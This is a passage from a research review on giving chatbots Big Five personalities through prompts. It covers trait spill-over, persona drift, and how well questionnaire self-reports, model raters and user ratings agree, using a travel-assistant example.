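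The effect of style could also depend on the role. The emotional style lowered the conscientiousness score of the conscientious chat partner, but not of the conscientious salesperson or customer. Results were broadly similar in English and Japanese, with a few exceptions. For instance, a neurotic salesperson with a rational style seemed calmer in Japanese than in English.

Several features of the design affect how far these results apply elsewhere. The prompt capped every reply at 40 words, so a talkative assistant could not show its personality by writing at length. Nagao and colleagues tested only the high end of each trait. This makes a large increase harder to achieve for agreeableness, which is already high by default, and easier for neuroticism, which is low by default and whose prompt used words as strong as "self-pitying" and "unstable". In chat, every conversation with the neuroticism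 prompt received the maximum score.

The ratings are also more dependable for some traits than for others. A second model's scores for the same conversations correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. Human users may disagree with both models. Zou and colleagues found that users perceived low neuroticism even in chatbots prompted to be highly neurotic.

### Spill-over from one trait to another

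Setting one trait can shift others that the prompt never mentions. In *Robots with Attitudes*, for example, readers also found the agreeable chatbot more conscientious and emotionally stable. Reusens and colleagues studied this effect systematically, using personas that specified a mood, an occupation, a political stance or a Big Five personality. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and replied to open questions, with and without a follow-up.

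To measure consistency, they labelled each response (as happy or sad, for example) and calculated the entropy of the labels:

entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log(number of possible labels)

P(x) is the share of responses with label x, and a lower score means more consistent responses. With two labels, a model scores 0 if it always sounds happy, 0.72 if it sounds happy 80% of the time, and 1 if it sounds happy half the time.

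The next table shows how consistently each model expressed Big Five traits under two kinds of persona. One kind described a personality, and the other gave only an occupation, such as nurse or pilot.

| Model | Entropy with a personality persona | Entropy with an occupation persona |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.22 |
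| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.16 |

All five models expressed a more consistent personality when the prompt gave them a job than when it described a personality. The personality personas covered every combination of high and low traits, including antagonistic and careless ones that models don't sustain well. A nurse or pilot persona lets the model keep its default character, adjusted by whatever it associates with the job. A consistent personality therefore doesn't show that a model is following its prompt.

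Reusens and colleagues trace spill-over to defaults and stereotypes. In Qwen, the sad persona came across as more introverted, less conscientious and less open than the happy one. Right-wing and authoritarian personas seemed less agreeable than their opposites. Every occupational persona except the economist was extraverted. A travel company that calls its assistant a "tour guide" may therefore get some extraversion without asking for it.

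In surveys, essays and posts, models expressed the characteristics set in their prompt more consistently than those it left out. In conversational replies to open questions, Reusens and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two, perhaps because a question about favourite music, for example, gives a model few chances to show that it is conscientious.

Correlations between traits in people are only a rough guide to which traits will change together in a model. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained models towards one tendency at a time and measured changes in the others. The human correlations predicted these changes only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Prompting might produce a different pattern from training. Still, a designer who sets one trait by prompt can't assume that the others will change as the human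 correlations suggest, and needs to measure all five.

### Drift over a long conversation

The often-cited figure of eight turns before a persona drifts comes from Li and colleagues (2024). As *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes, they observed it in Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, chatting with itself. Li and colleagues suspected that the model paid less attention to the system prompt as the conversation grew longer. Newer models also drift, at a speed that depends on the persona and the kind of conversation.

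Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, over more than 100 rounds of conversation. The models played eight fictional characters, such as Michael Scott from *The Office*. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about its life, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers stopped each conversation at ten points to ask the model the same test questions.

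The chatbots drifted out of character in both kinds of conversation, but faster when the user had tasks to complete. Their Big Five scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. By the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the persona's answers from the default ones. Larger models stayed in character better, but even the largest drifted. Few users will see the full effect, since these conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats.

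More recent models can drift much sooner. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four models rated the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. By the rates they report, roughly 8 of those 20 points were lost between the fourth and eighth messages, which is within the length of a short customer chat.

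This steep fall may not carry over fully to a trait such as extraversion. A student can show distraction vividly when describing a chaotic lesson and have fewer chances to show it later, so some of the fall may reflect the topic rather than a weakening persona. The same four models both played the students and rated them, with no human check.

The direction of drift matters as much as its speed. If a personality fades towards a friendly default, a very kind assistant can lose much of its prompt's influence and still seem kind, while a blunt one will gradually become friendlier. Leins and colleagues left out the default and low-intensity students for a similar reason, since earlier work had found almost no drift in them.

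Some conversations move a model away from its default character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models without an assigned persona through conversations of up to 15 turns, measuring their position along a direction in their internal activations. This direction is similar to the persona vectors that other researchers use for single traits. The models stayed close to the usual assistant character in coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it when a simulated user worked through emotional problems or discussed AI self-awareness. A chatbot's personality will probably stay steadier with a customer who asks for a packing list than with one who wants to talk about a fear of flying.

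Leins and colleagues slowed the drift by adding hidden reminders to the conversation, each of which applied only to the student's next reply. After the first eight messages, repeating the whole persona prompt at intervals slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method used another model to spot which behaviours had faded and write a specific correction, such as telling the student to show more restlessness. This slowed the decline by 87%, although the corrections targeted the same questionnaire items used to measure success.

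Repeating the prompt had a short-lived effect. With three repeats at fixed points, the score stayed roughly steady in stretches of the chat that included a repeat and fell by about 5 points in those that did not. A travel company that wants its assistant to stay energetic would therefore need to resend the personality prompt every few messages, but it would not need a second model to monitor the chat.

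## Checking a personality prompt with questionnaires and model raters

Most designers check a personality prompt by giving the chatbot a questionnaire, or by having a second model read its conversations and score its traits. They never ask users whether the prompt worked. Both methods are quick and cheap. A questionnaire mostly tests whether the model has interpreted the prompt correctly. Scoring the chatbot's replies is closer to what the designer wants to know, but a model's scores don't always match people's.

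### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a test by its reliability (whether its scores are consistent) and its validity (whether it measures what it is meant to measure). Validity takes several forms, shown here for the travel assistant.

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Items for the same trait give consistent answers | An assistant that agrees it "is full of energy" also agrees that it is talkative |
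| Convergent validity | Different tests of one trait agree | Versions that score high on extraversion in a 15-item questionnaire also do so in a 300-item one |
| Discriminant validity | Scores for different traits stay separate | Versions that score higher on extraversion don't automatically score higher on openness |
| Criterion validity | Scores go with other qualities that research links to the trait | Versions that score high on agreeableness score low on a test of aggression |
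| Predictive validity | Scores forecast later behaviour | Versions that score high on conscientiousness make fewer budget mistakes |

A common measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. Suppose three extraversion items each have a variance of 1. If the answers are perfectly correlated, their total has a variance of 9 and alpha is 1. If the answers are uncorrelated, the total has a variance of 3 and alpha is 0.

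High reliability doesn't guarantee validity. An assistant could describe itself as energetic in every possible wording and still write dull replies.

### Why a high score can be circular

A model with "extremely energetic" in its prompt can agree that it "is full of energy" by matching the phrases, even if its replies to customers are flat. The designer therefore can't use the score to predict whether the replies will be lively. The same objection applies to the test of Trait Modulation Keys, in which 92.3% of scores fell in the intended band.

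A low score is more informative than a high one. If the prompt includes the word "energetic" and the model still doesn't describe itself as energetic, it has probably misread the prompt, or its training works against the trait. A questionnaire is therefore a reasonable way to reject a prompt, but a high score is weak evidence that the prompt works.

Models can recognise what a questionnaire measures even without a personality prompt. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, asked models whether particular items measured particular traits. The models' average accuracy score (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.83 on a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, but 0.09 on realistic exchanges, in which a reply to a user's question expressed a trait or value without naming it.

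The researchers then rewrote the items to make the traits less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps talking after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in the models' answers with the original wording, but only 24% with the new wording. The rewritten items may also measure the traits less well, but the drop suggests that much of the original consistency came from obvious wording.

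Song and colleagues also measured how likely eight models were to give certain prewritten replies to real questions. People had already linked these replies to traits by rating them. The resulting rankings of each model's five traits had an average correlation of only 0.26 with those from the 44-item questionnaire, while two questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.77. People's questionnaire scores did help predict which replies they found similar to their own thinking, so the weak result for models isn't simply due to unsuitable replies. Still, a model writing freely might give a reply quite different from the prewritten ones.

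### What The Personality Illusion tested

*The Personality Illusion* tested whether models' questionnaire scores predict their behaviour. The researchers gave twelve models trained as assistants a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour and pursue goals. The models ranged from a small version of Qwen 2.5 to Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model answered 27 times, under different default system prompts and randomness settings. The models also completed tasks based on psychology experiments.

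| Task | What the model did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards brought rewards and bad ones penalties | Willingness to take risks |
| Social bias | Matched terms for two social groups with contrasting attributes, such as "good" and "bad" | Preference for one group |
| Honesty | Answered factual questions, half with invented names or things added, and rated its confidence twice | Whether its confidence matched its accuracy and stayed the same on review |
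| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion | Whether it switched to the user's view |

Research on people suggests a direction for most links between personality traits and behavior on tasks. For example, extraverts tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all links, significant or not, the largest Qwen model matched the human direction 82% of the time. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but neither was clearly better than chance.

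The models had no assigned personality in this part of the study, so their scores varied only through randomness and small differences between default prompts. Scores that vary so little can't predict much. A further experiment avoided this problem by adding prompts that described the model as agreeable. The researchers then checked whether they could tell from a model's scores that it had such a prompt.

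Self-reported agreeableness strongly predicted whether a model had been given the agreeableness prompt, with regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4, depending on the prompt's wording. Sycophancy predicted it weakly at best, with coefficients between −0.05 and 0.32, although agreeable people tend to be more sycophantic. A prompt for self-regulation also changed the models' self-reports without reliably changing how many cards they turned over.

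The travel company might not mind this result, since it may want an assistant that sympathises over a cancelled flight and still warns the customer that the new connection is too short. The tasks measured choices, but customers may judge kindness largely by tone, so a prompt could fail these tests and still work in conversation. The result is more worrying for conscientiousness, because an assistant that only sounds organised may get the bookings wrong.

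### Asking about specific behaviour

Even in people, broad traits predict specific behaviour only weakly, with correlations rarely above 0.20. Some of the same researchers therefore tested narrower questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about the task they were going to do, for example, whether they intended to turn over cards carefully.

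When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers correlated with their behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. The most predictive Big Five traits correlated at only 0.06 to 0.07. On the bias task, models that reported stronger intentions to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers.

Part of the improvement came from the model's earlier answers in the conversation. When the task took place in a new conversation, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 character descriptions as prompts. These made the self-reports more stable between conversations, but did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it.

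A designer should test behaviour in a fresh conversation, since customers won't be talking to an assistant that has just filled in a questionnaire. The questions should also be about the behaviour that matters. Asking the assistant whether it would check a total against a budget is probably more useful than asking whether it "is reliable", but asking it to plan a trip within a budget is a better test than either.

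### The case for questionnaires

The best evidence for questionnaires comes from Serapio-García and colleagues. Before trying their adjective prompts, they gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and 11 tests of related qualities, such as aggression and creativity. These prompts contained everyday biographies but no trait adjectives, so the models had no list of traits to repeat. They put each item in a separate prompt so that models couldn't copy their earlier answers.

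Trained assistants did far better than models without that training. For GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90, well above the correlations between different traits. For the base version of Llama 2 70B, which had no assistant training, the average was 0.00. In the larger assistants, high agreeableness went with low aggression, as it does in people. So questionnaires don't produce a consistent personality from every model. But the related tests were also questionnaires, and a model that can identify what each item measures could give consistent answers across them.

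The researchers anticipated this objection and compared the scores with the social media posts that the models wrote under the adjective prompts. Across four models, questionnaire scores correlated at 0.67 on average with the personality that a text-analysis program found in the posts, compared with 0.38 for people. So the scores did predict the generated text in this task.

However, the same prompts produced both the scores and the posts, and these prompts ranged from one extreme of each trait to the other. People vary less, so a high correlation is harder to reach in human studies. The designer also knows which trait level the prompt asks for, so the questionnaire is useful only if it adds to that knowledge. A stricter test would compare several prompts that all ask for "extremely energetic" and check whether those with the highest scores also produce the liveliest replies.

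### How closely self-reports match in people

In the 2007 meta-analysis by Connolly and colleagues, people's self-ratings correlated with other people's ratings of them at only about 0.36, which means the two sets of ratings share about 13% of their variation (0.36 squared). A chatbot whose self-report correlated with users' ratings at 0.36 would be doing as well as the average person, so perfect agreement would be the wrong standard for it.

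A model's questionnaire answers can be a poor guide to how people perceive its behaviour. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers formed five factors, which Contreras used in place of the Big Five. When 151 people rated the models' replies to ordinary requests, their ratings correlated with the models' self-reports at only 0.09 on average.

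The size of a good correlation depends on what the study compares.

| Comparison | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings and other people's ratings | 0.36 | 0.09 (Contreras) |
| Questionnaire scores and personality estimated from posts | 0.38 | 0.67 (Serapio-García and colleagues) |
| Broad traits and a specific behaviour | Rarely above 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.07 at best (Kocielnik and colleagues) |
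| Answers about a specific behaviour and that behaviour | 0.47 | 0.40 in the same conversation (Kocielnik and colleagues) |

People's self-ratings agree best with observers' ratings on traits that are easy to see and don't sound especially good or bad. Verbosity fits this pattern. In the study by Contreras, it had the highest correlation between models' self-reports and people's ratings, at 0.40, though with only 25 models the true value could be zero. Guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests, doesn't fit. People rated it more consistently than any other factor, yet the correlation with self-reports was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, was slightly less guarded than average according to its self-report, while people rated it as much more guarded.

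These models had no personality prompts, so the results concern their default characters. But Zou and colleagues also found that the self-reports of chatbots with prompted personalities differed from users' impressions of them.

### How a second model rates the replies

A model rater, often called an LLM judge, scores the personality shown in a transcript. The designer gives it the chatbot's replies, a description of each trait and a rating scale, but not the personality prompt. This removes the circularity, because the rater can't base its scores on the prompt's words "extremely energetic".

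Raters can score a whole conversation, as in the study by Nagao and colleagues, or one reply at a time. In *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (2025), a Gemini model labelled each reply from a poetry chatbot as introverted or extraverted and gave a short reason. In both studies, the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, and the researchers chose another company's model as the rater because models may favour text that resembles their own.

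Earlier interview-style tests combined questionnaires with model raters. InCharacter, for example, turned questionnaire statements into open questions for chatbots playing fictional characters, and another model scored the answers. Matching phrases from the prompt helps a chatbot less in an open answer than in a numerical rating. But the chatbot is still describing itself, and an assistant that talks eagerly about travel might handle a hotel booking in a flat tone.

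### How closely model raters agree with people

Contreras compares model raters with people. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 2,500 replies from the 25 models, and the human raters scored 300 of the same replies. The table shows the correlations between the three measures.

| Factor | Model raters and people | Self-report and people | Self-report and model raters |
|---|---|---|---|
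| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| Guardedness | 0.63 | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Model raters agreed with human ratings much better than self-reports did, with an average correlation of 0.51. This is a good result, because the human ratings were so noisy that even a perfect measure could have reached only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. Deference was the exception, with a correlation too low to distinguish reliably from zero.

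For responsiveness, the model raters' scores matched the models' self-reports almost as well as they matched people's ratings, but people's ratings had little connection to the self-reports. A designer who checked the questionnaire only against model raters would have wrongly concluded that it worked. This pattern is only suggestive because it comes from 25 models, but it is a reason to include some human ratings. Model raters also relied more on length than people did. Their verbosity scores correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people.

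There is less evidence on the Big Five. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared their model rater with one of the researchers on 50 personality ratings. The two gave the same score 62% of the time and were within one point 88% of the time. Being within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, because a rater who always answered 3 would meet it except on the 1s and 5s.

Nagao and colleagues compared two model raters, which agreed most about neuroticism and least about agreeableness. Their scores correlated at 0.50 for agreeableness and at 0.76 to 0.82 for the three traits in between. The 0.50 may overstate the disagreement, because the raters' average agreeableness scores for each version of the chatbot typically differed by only 0.3 of a point. If nearly every chatbot seemed agreeable, the scores would have varied little, which could lower the correlation. Nagao and colleagues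 caution that agreement between two models doesn't show that people would give the same scores.

Small differences between scores call for particular caution. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) treats detailed numerical ratings from models as unreliable and uses a rater only to sort material into three broad categories. Even then, judged against human labels, about a fifth of the cases the rater picked out were wrong (precision 0.79), and it missed nearly a fifth of those it should have found (recall 0.82).

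A rater can also rank personalities fairly well but misjudge their level. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model talked with people and estimated their Big Five traits. Its estimates correlated with their questionnaire scores at 0.38 to 0.58, which ranges from slightly above to well above the average for human observers. But its scores for agreeableness and extraversion differed significantly from the questionnaire results. A travel company could probably trust such a rater's ranking of two assistants by extraversion more than an individual score, such as 3.8.

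The company could check a model rater by asking several people to score a sample of the same transcripts and comparing their scores with the model's for each trait. A rater that passes this test predicts the opinion of someone reading a finished conversation, which may differ from the opinion of the user who took part in it. Researchers can instead train a rater on users' own scores, but they have to collect those scores first.

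## Which traits users perceived in 500 prompted chatbots

Zou and colleagues had 500 people each talk with a different chatbot and rate its personality. Every chatbot had a known personality prompt and had answered questionnaires about itself, so the researchers could directly compare intended, self-reported and perceived traits. Users clearly noticed whether a chatbot was high or low in agreeableness. They noticed differences in the other four traits much less, although the chatbots' self-reports suggested that the prompts had worked for all five.

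### How the study worked

Zou and colleagues first released the paper in November 2024, and the Conference on Language Modeling accepted it in 2025. Each personality prompt set one trait high or low and left out the other four. It named the trait and the level, then added five adjectives qualified by "extremely". A prompt for high agreeableness, for instance, included "extremely kind" and "extremely honest".

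The adjectives came from Serapio-García and colleagues' list of 104. Zou and colleagues drew five at random, ten times for each end of each trait, which gave 100 personality descriptions. They paired each description with each of five task prompts to make the 500 chatbots.

| Task | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|
| Job interview | Played a human resources representative and asked about initiative, helping colleagues and following rules |
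| Public service | Helped with problems at work, such as allocating resources or managing a crisis |
| Social support | Listened to a personal concern and responded with techniques from counselling |
| Travel planning | Helped the user plan a trip to suit their preferences |
| Guided learning | Helped the user understand a complex topic |

All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the randomness setting at zero. Every task used the same 100 descriptions, so stronger adjectives can't explain why a trait is easier to see in one task than in another.

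The participants were English speakers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They chatted freely with the chatbot for eight or nine turns on average, then rated it on the 15 items of the BFI-2-XS. The session took 10 to 15 minutes.

This is a between-subjects design, so no user could compare a kind chatbot with an unkind one. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) used the same design for its chatbot experiments because people who meet several versions may exaggerate the differences. The design is also closer to normal use, since a travel company's customers, for example, would usually meet only one version of its assistant.

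For the self-reports, GPT-4o answered the same 15 items and two longer questionnaires, the 60-item BFI-2 and the 120-item IPIP-NEO-120.

### How much of each trait users saw

The average self-reported difference between chatbots with high and low settings was 3.4 to 3.8 points, depending on the trait, out of a possible 4 on the questionnaires' 1-to-5 scale. The table shows users' ratings, averaged over the five tasks. The last column divides the perceived difference by the self-reported one.

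| Trait | Perceived score, high setting | Perceived score, low setting | Difference | Share of the self-reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.11 | 1.69 | 2.42 | About 72% |
| Neuroticism | 2.76 | 1.79 | 0.97 | About 26% |
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 3.27 | 0.73 | About 20% |
| Conscientiousness | 4.14 | 3.55 | 0.59 | About 16% |
| Openness | 3.75 | 3.29 | 0.47 | About 13% |

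Agreeableness had the smallest self-reported difference of the five traits but by far the largest difference perceived by users. A designer who ranked the prompts by questionnaire results would therefore have put agreeableness last.

People's tendency to avoid the ends of a rating scale can't account for much of why the differences are so small. The same people rated all five traits on the same scale, and they gave the disagreeable chatbots an average of 1.69.

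Agreeableness was the only trait for which users' average ratings of the high and low settings fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, 3. Users rated chatbots set to low extraversion as slightly extraverted, those set to low openness as slightly open, and those set to low conscientiousness as fairly conscientious. They rated chatbots set to high neuroticism as fairly calm.

The perception gap shows the same split. If "extremely" counts as a 5 at the high end and a 1 at the low end, the gap was between 0.7 and 1.3 points for six of the ten settings, and between 2.2 and 2.6 points for the other four (low extraversion, low conscientiousness, low openness and high neuroticism). On these figures, users would consider an assistant prompted to be "extremely disorganised" reasonably well organised.

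Those four settings mostly go against the model's default character, which may explain why some settings are hard to produce. But low agreeableness also goes against it, and users noticed that at once, so something else must make unkindness easier to produce or notice than disorganisation.

The study had no chatbot without a personality prompt for comparison, so the small gaps at the favourable end don't show that those prompts worked. Users gave the "extremely" conscientious chatbots 4.14, but they might have given GPT-4o much the same score without the prompt.

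Dregger and colleagues included an unprompted version in each of their three experiments, and in one it clearly changed the conclusion. In that experiment, 88 people watched a video of a chatbot handling a returned package and rated its helpfulness. The version designed to be highly service-oriented scored 4.23, the deliberately unhelpful version scored 2.20, and the version with replies written by GPT-4o without special instructions scored 4.28. Nearly all of the visible effect therefore came from making the chatbot less helpful. Service orientation isn't a Big Five trait, but prompting could easily have added just as little to the kind and organised chatbots in the larger study.

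### Which tasks brought the traits out

How much users perceived also depended on their task. The next table gives the difference between the high and low settings for each task. An asterisk marks a p-value below .05, meaning chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty.

| Trait | Job interview | Public service | Social support | Travel planning | Guided learning |
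|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 2.63* | 2.40* | 2.63* | 1.77* | 2.67* |
| Neuroticism | 1.10* | 0.70* | 0.57 | 1.60* | 0.90 |
| Extraversion | 0.30 | 1.44* | 0.43 | 1.17* | 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.40 | 1.14* | −0.04 | 1.40* | 0.03 |
| Openness | 0.20 | 0.67* | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

Agreeableness passes in all five tasks, neuroticism in three, extraversion and conscientiousness in two each, and openness in one, where the result is almost exactly on the threshold. That makes 13 of the 25 comparisons, when we would expect about one by chance. Scores were higher in the high setting for every trait and task except conscientiousness in social support, and Zou and colleagues conclude from this that their personality settings worked. But 12 of the 25 differences are too small to distinguish from chance, and the paper's table of significance tests has asterisks beside some p-values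 above .05.

Users perceived the four weaker traits (all but agreeableness) mainly in two of the five tasks. The two versions of the chatbot differed by an average of 1.2 points on these traits in travel planning and 1.0 in public service, but only 0.3 to 0.5 in the other three tasks. The difference varied most between tasks for conscientiousness. The careless travel planner scored 3.20 and the careful one 4.60, while in guided learning both versions scored about 4.2.

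The outlines in the task prompts may be part of the reason, since a tutor that works through a topic step by step will look organised anyway. A travel plan gives a chatbot more chances to be visibly careless, for example by scheduling a museum visit on a day the museum is closed. This explanation is a guess, because the ratings don't show which replies users had in mind.

A task prompt doesn't always override a personality prompt, though. The social support chatbots had instructions based on empathy and reflective listening, yet users rated the disagreeable ones 1.87 on average for agreeableness and the agreeable ones 4.50. Five words such as "unkind" were apparently enough to override much of the counselling manner, at least in GPT-4o.

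These results are more encouraging for the travel company than the salesperson experiment by Nagao and colleagues, in which most personalities looked alike once the chatbot was selling electronics. In travel planning, users could tell the high and low versions apart on four of the five traits. The difference for agreeableness was 1.77 points, only slightly larger than for neuroticism (1.60) and conscientiousness (1.40).

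Users perceived agreeableness less strongly in this task, giving the "extremely" agreeable travel assistants an average of only 3.27. In every other task, the agreeable chatbots scored at least 4.10. The ratings varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.25, so some users must have found the assistant kind while others didn't. Questions about hotels may give an assistant little chance to show that it "is compassionate, has a soft heart", one of the items users later rated.

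### How well self-reports matched the ratings

The chatbots' scores for the same trait agreed closely across the three questionnaires, with an average correlation of 0.85. This mainly shows that the model responded to its prompt consistently.

The chatbots' self-reports correlated with users' ratings at 0.58 for agreeableness and between 0.20 and 0.33 for the other traits. The two measures therefore shared about a third of their variation for agreeableness and between 4% and 11% for the rest.

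Agreement was much higher for agreeableness than the average of 0.36 for people, and the best of the other traits came close to that average. But prompts for opposite extremes make agreement easier to reach, so it would probably have been lower for chatbots with moderate personalities.

The correlation between chatbots' self-reports and users' perceptions was highest for agreeableness in every task, while the correlations for the other traits varied by task. In social support, the correlation for conscientiousness was negative, so chatbots that described themselves as more organised tended to seem slightly less organised to users. The self-reports didn't take the task into account, so they couldn't be used to predict these differences. A designer who gives the travel assistant and a homework tutor the same personality prompt will get the same questionnaire score for both, even though users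 may notice the trait in only one of them.

Comparing overall averages would also have hidden the problem. Users' ratings and the chatbots' self-reports had similar means across the sample, because half of the settings for each trait were high and half were low, and these largely cancelled out. But the self-reports varied far more from one chatbot to the next than users' ratings did.

Trait scores were also more strongly correlated in the chatbots' self-reports than in users' ratings, for every pair of traits except conscientiousness and openness. A designer who tests for spill-over by giving the chatbot a questionnaire may therefore find more of it than users would notice.

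Zou and colleagues also tested whether the chatbots' self-reported traits predict how people experience the conversation. Participants filled in a separate user experience questionnaire after the chat. The self-reports correlated only weakly with the results, so a designer could not use them to pick the version that people would most enjoy using. Users' ratings of the chatbots' personalities can't be fairly compared with the self-reports on this test, because the same person rates both the personality and the experience within a few minutes, and someone who enjoyed the chat may rate everything about the chatbot more favourably.

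### A rater trained on users' scores

Zou and colleagues collected 500 conversations, each with a set of user ratings, and fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) to predict those ratings. For agreeableness, its predictions correlated with users' scores at 0.77, compared with 0.58 for self-reports. For extraversion, the correlation was only 0.28, no better than a questionnaire's.

The result for agreeableness is good enough to be useful. Before release, a company could run a new prompt through some test conversations and get a reasonable idea of whether customers will find the assistant kind. It should still check the rater against a few real users, because the rater was trained on five tasks and one chatbot model and may rely on cues that don't apply to another product.

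The weak result for extraversion has at least three possible causes. GPT-4o's replies may show few signs of extraversion, which would make the trait hard for even a perfect reader to detect. Users may also disagree about what extraversion looks like in a chatbot, in which case no rater could predict one user's opinion from the text. Or 500 conversations may be too few to learn from, since only 100 of them involved an extraversion prompt.

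More human ratings of the same conversations would help separate these causes. If ten people read one transcript and agree that the chatbot is outgoing, the transcript contains signs that the rater is missing. If they disagree, better training won't help much. Zou and colleagues released the conversations along with the ratings, so other researchers can collect more ratings without recruiting another 500 users.

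A company without users' scores to train on could try the method in *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025). It gives each of several observer models a relationship with the chatbot, such as friend, relative or coworker, and has each one talk with the chatbot before rating its personality. The observers' ratings were closer to human judgements than the chatbot's self-reports were, and averaging ratings from more observers improved the results, up to about five to seven observers.

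### How precise the ratings are

The 500 participants were divided among five traits, two levels and five tasks, so only ten people rated each combination. In travel planning, the difference of 1.40 points for conscientiousness has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.2, and the interval for agreeableness is about 0.8 to 2.8. The order of the traits within any one task is therefore unreliable.

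The averages over all five tasks are much more reliable, because each compares two groups of 50 people. The interval for agreeableness is about 2.0 to 2.8 points. The intervals for the other four traits all fall between 0.1 and 1.4 points and overlap heavily. The data therefore strongly support that users perceived agreeableness best, and give some evidence that every trait had at least a small effect. They don't establish that neuroticism is easier to perceive than extraversion, or that openness is the hardest trait to perceive.

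Each chatbot also had only one rater. If a user gave an "extremely energetic" chatbot a 2 for extraversion, the reason could be the five adjectives in that prompt, the way the conversation went or the user's own idea of what energetic means. Contreras had a median of 37 ratings per model, and the average ratings still had reliabilities of only 0.31 to 0.62, depending on the quality being rated. Those models were harder to tell apart because they had no personality prompts and so differed less than the chatbots in this study. But the low reliabilities still suggest that a single user's rating contains a lot of noise.

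Another weakness is that users rated each trait with only three items. Dregger and colleagues found low reliability even with six. In their third experiment, 135 people chatted with a GPT-4o-mini assistant that helped them spot phishing emails, then rated it on the BFI-2-S, a 30-item version of the same questionnaire. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability, was 0.53 for openness, 0.46 for conscientiousness, 0.42 for both agreeableness and neuroticism, and 0.25 for extraversion. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The items also didn't group into the Big Five. In a five-factor analysis of the answers, the first factor mixed items from four traits.

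Cutting the number of items makes matters worse. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, predicts the effect:

new reliability = n × old reliability / (1 + (n − 1) × old reliability)

Here n is the questionnaire's new length divided by its old length. For a questionnaire half as long, n is 0.5, and a reliability of 0.42 falls to about 0.27. For extraversion, the reliability of 0.25 would fall to about 0.14.

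Reliability was probably higher for the 500 chatbots than these figures suggest. Dregger and colleagues varied how machine-like their assistant seemed but not its Big Five traits, so the assistants their participants rated may have differed little on those traits. When the things being rated are nearly the same, most of the variation in ratings is noise, which lowers alpha. In the larger study, some chatbots were extremely kind and others extremely unkind, so answers to the agreeableness items, at least, could reflect real differences.

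Unreliable items add random errors to individual ratings. These errors lower correlations but tend to cancel out in averages, so they can't explain why the high and low chatbots were only half a point apart on openness. The differences in the two tables are therefore safer evidence than the correlations of 0.20 to 0.33, which the errors may have lowered.

Irrelevant items are more of a problem for the averages. Zou and colleagues point out that "Love surprise parties", a statement from one of the longer questionnaires, is irrelevant to a project management chatbot. The short form has no items as irrelevant as that, but someone who has spent ten minutes on a travel plan may still not know whether the assistant "worries a lot". If these users choose a number near the middle, or one that fits their general impression, the high and low versions will look more alike than they are.

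One remedy would be to let users skip items they can't judge. Dregger and colleagues did this in their package-return experiment, with their own questionnaire for chatbots. They suspect it helped make the answers more consistent.

### Whether the pattern holds for other models and methods

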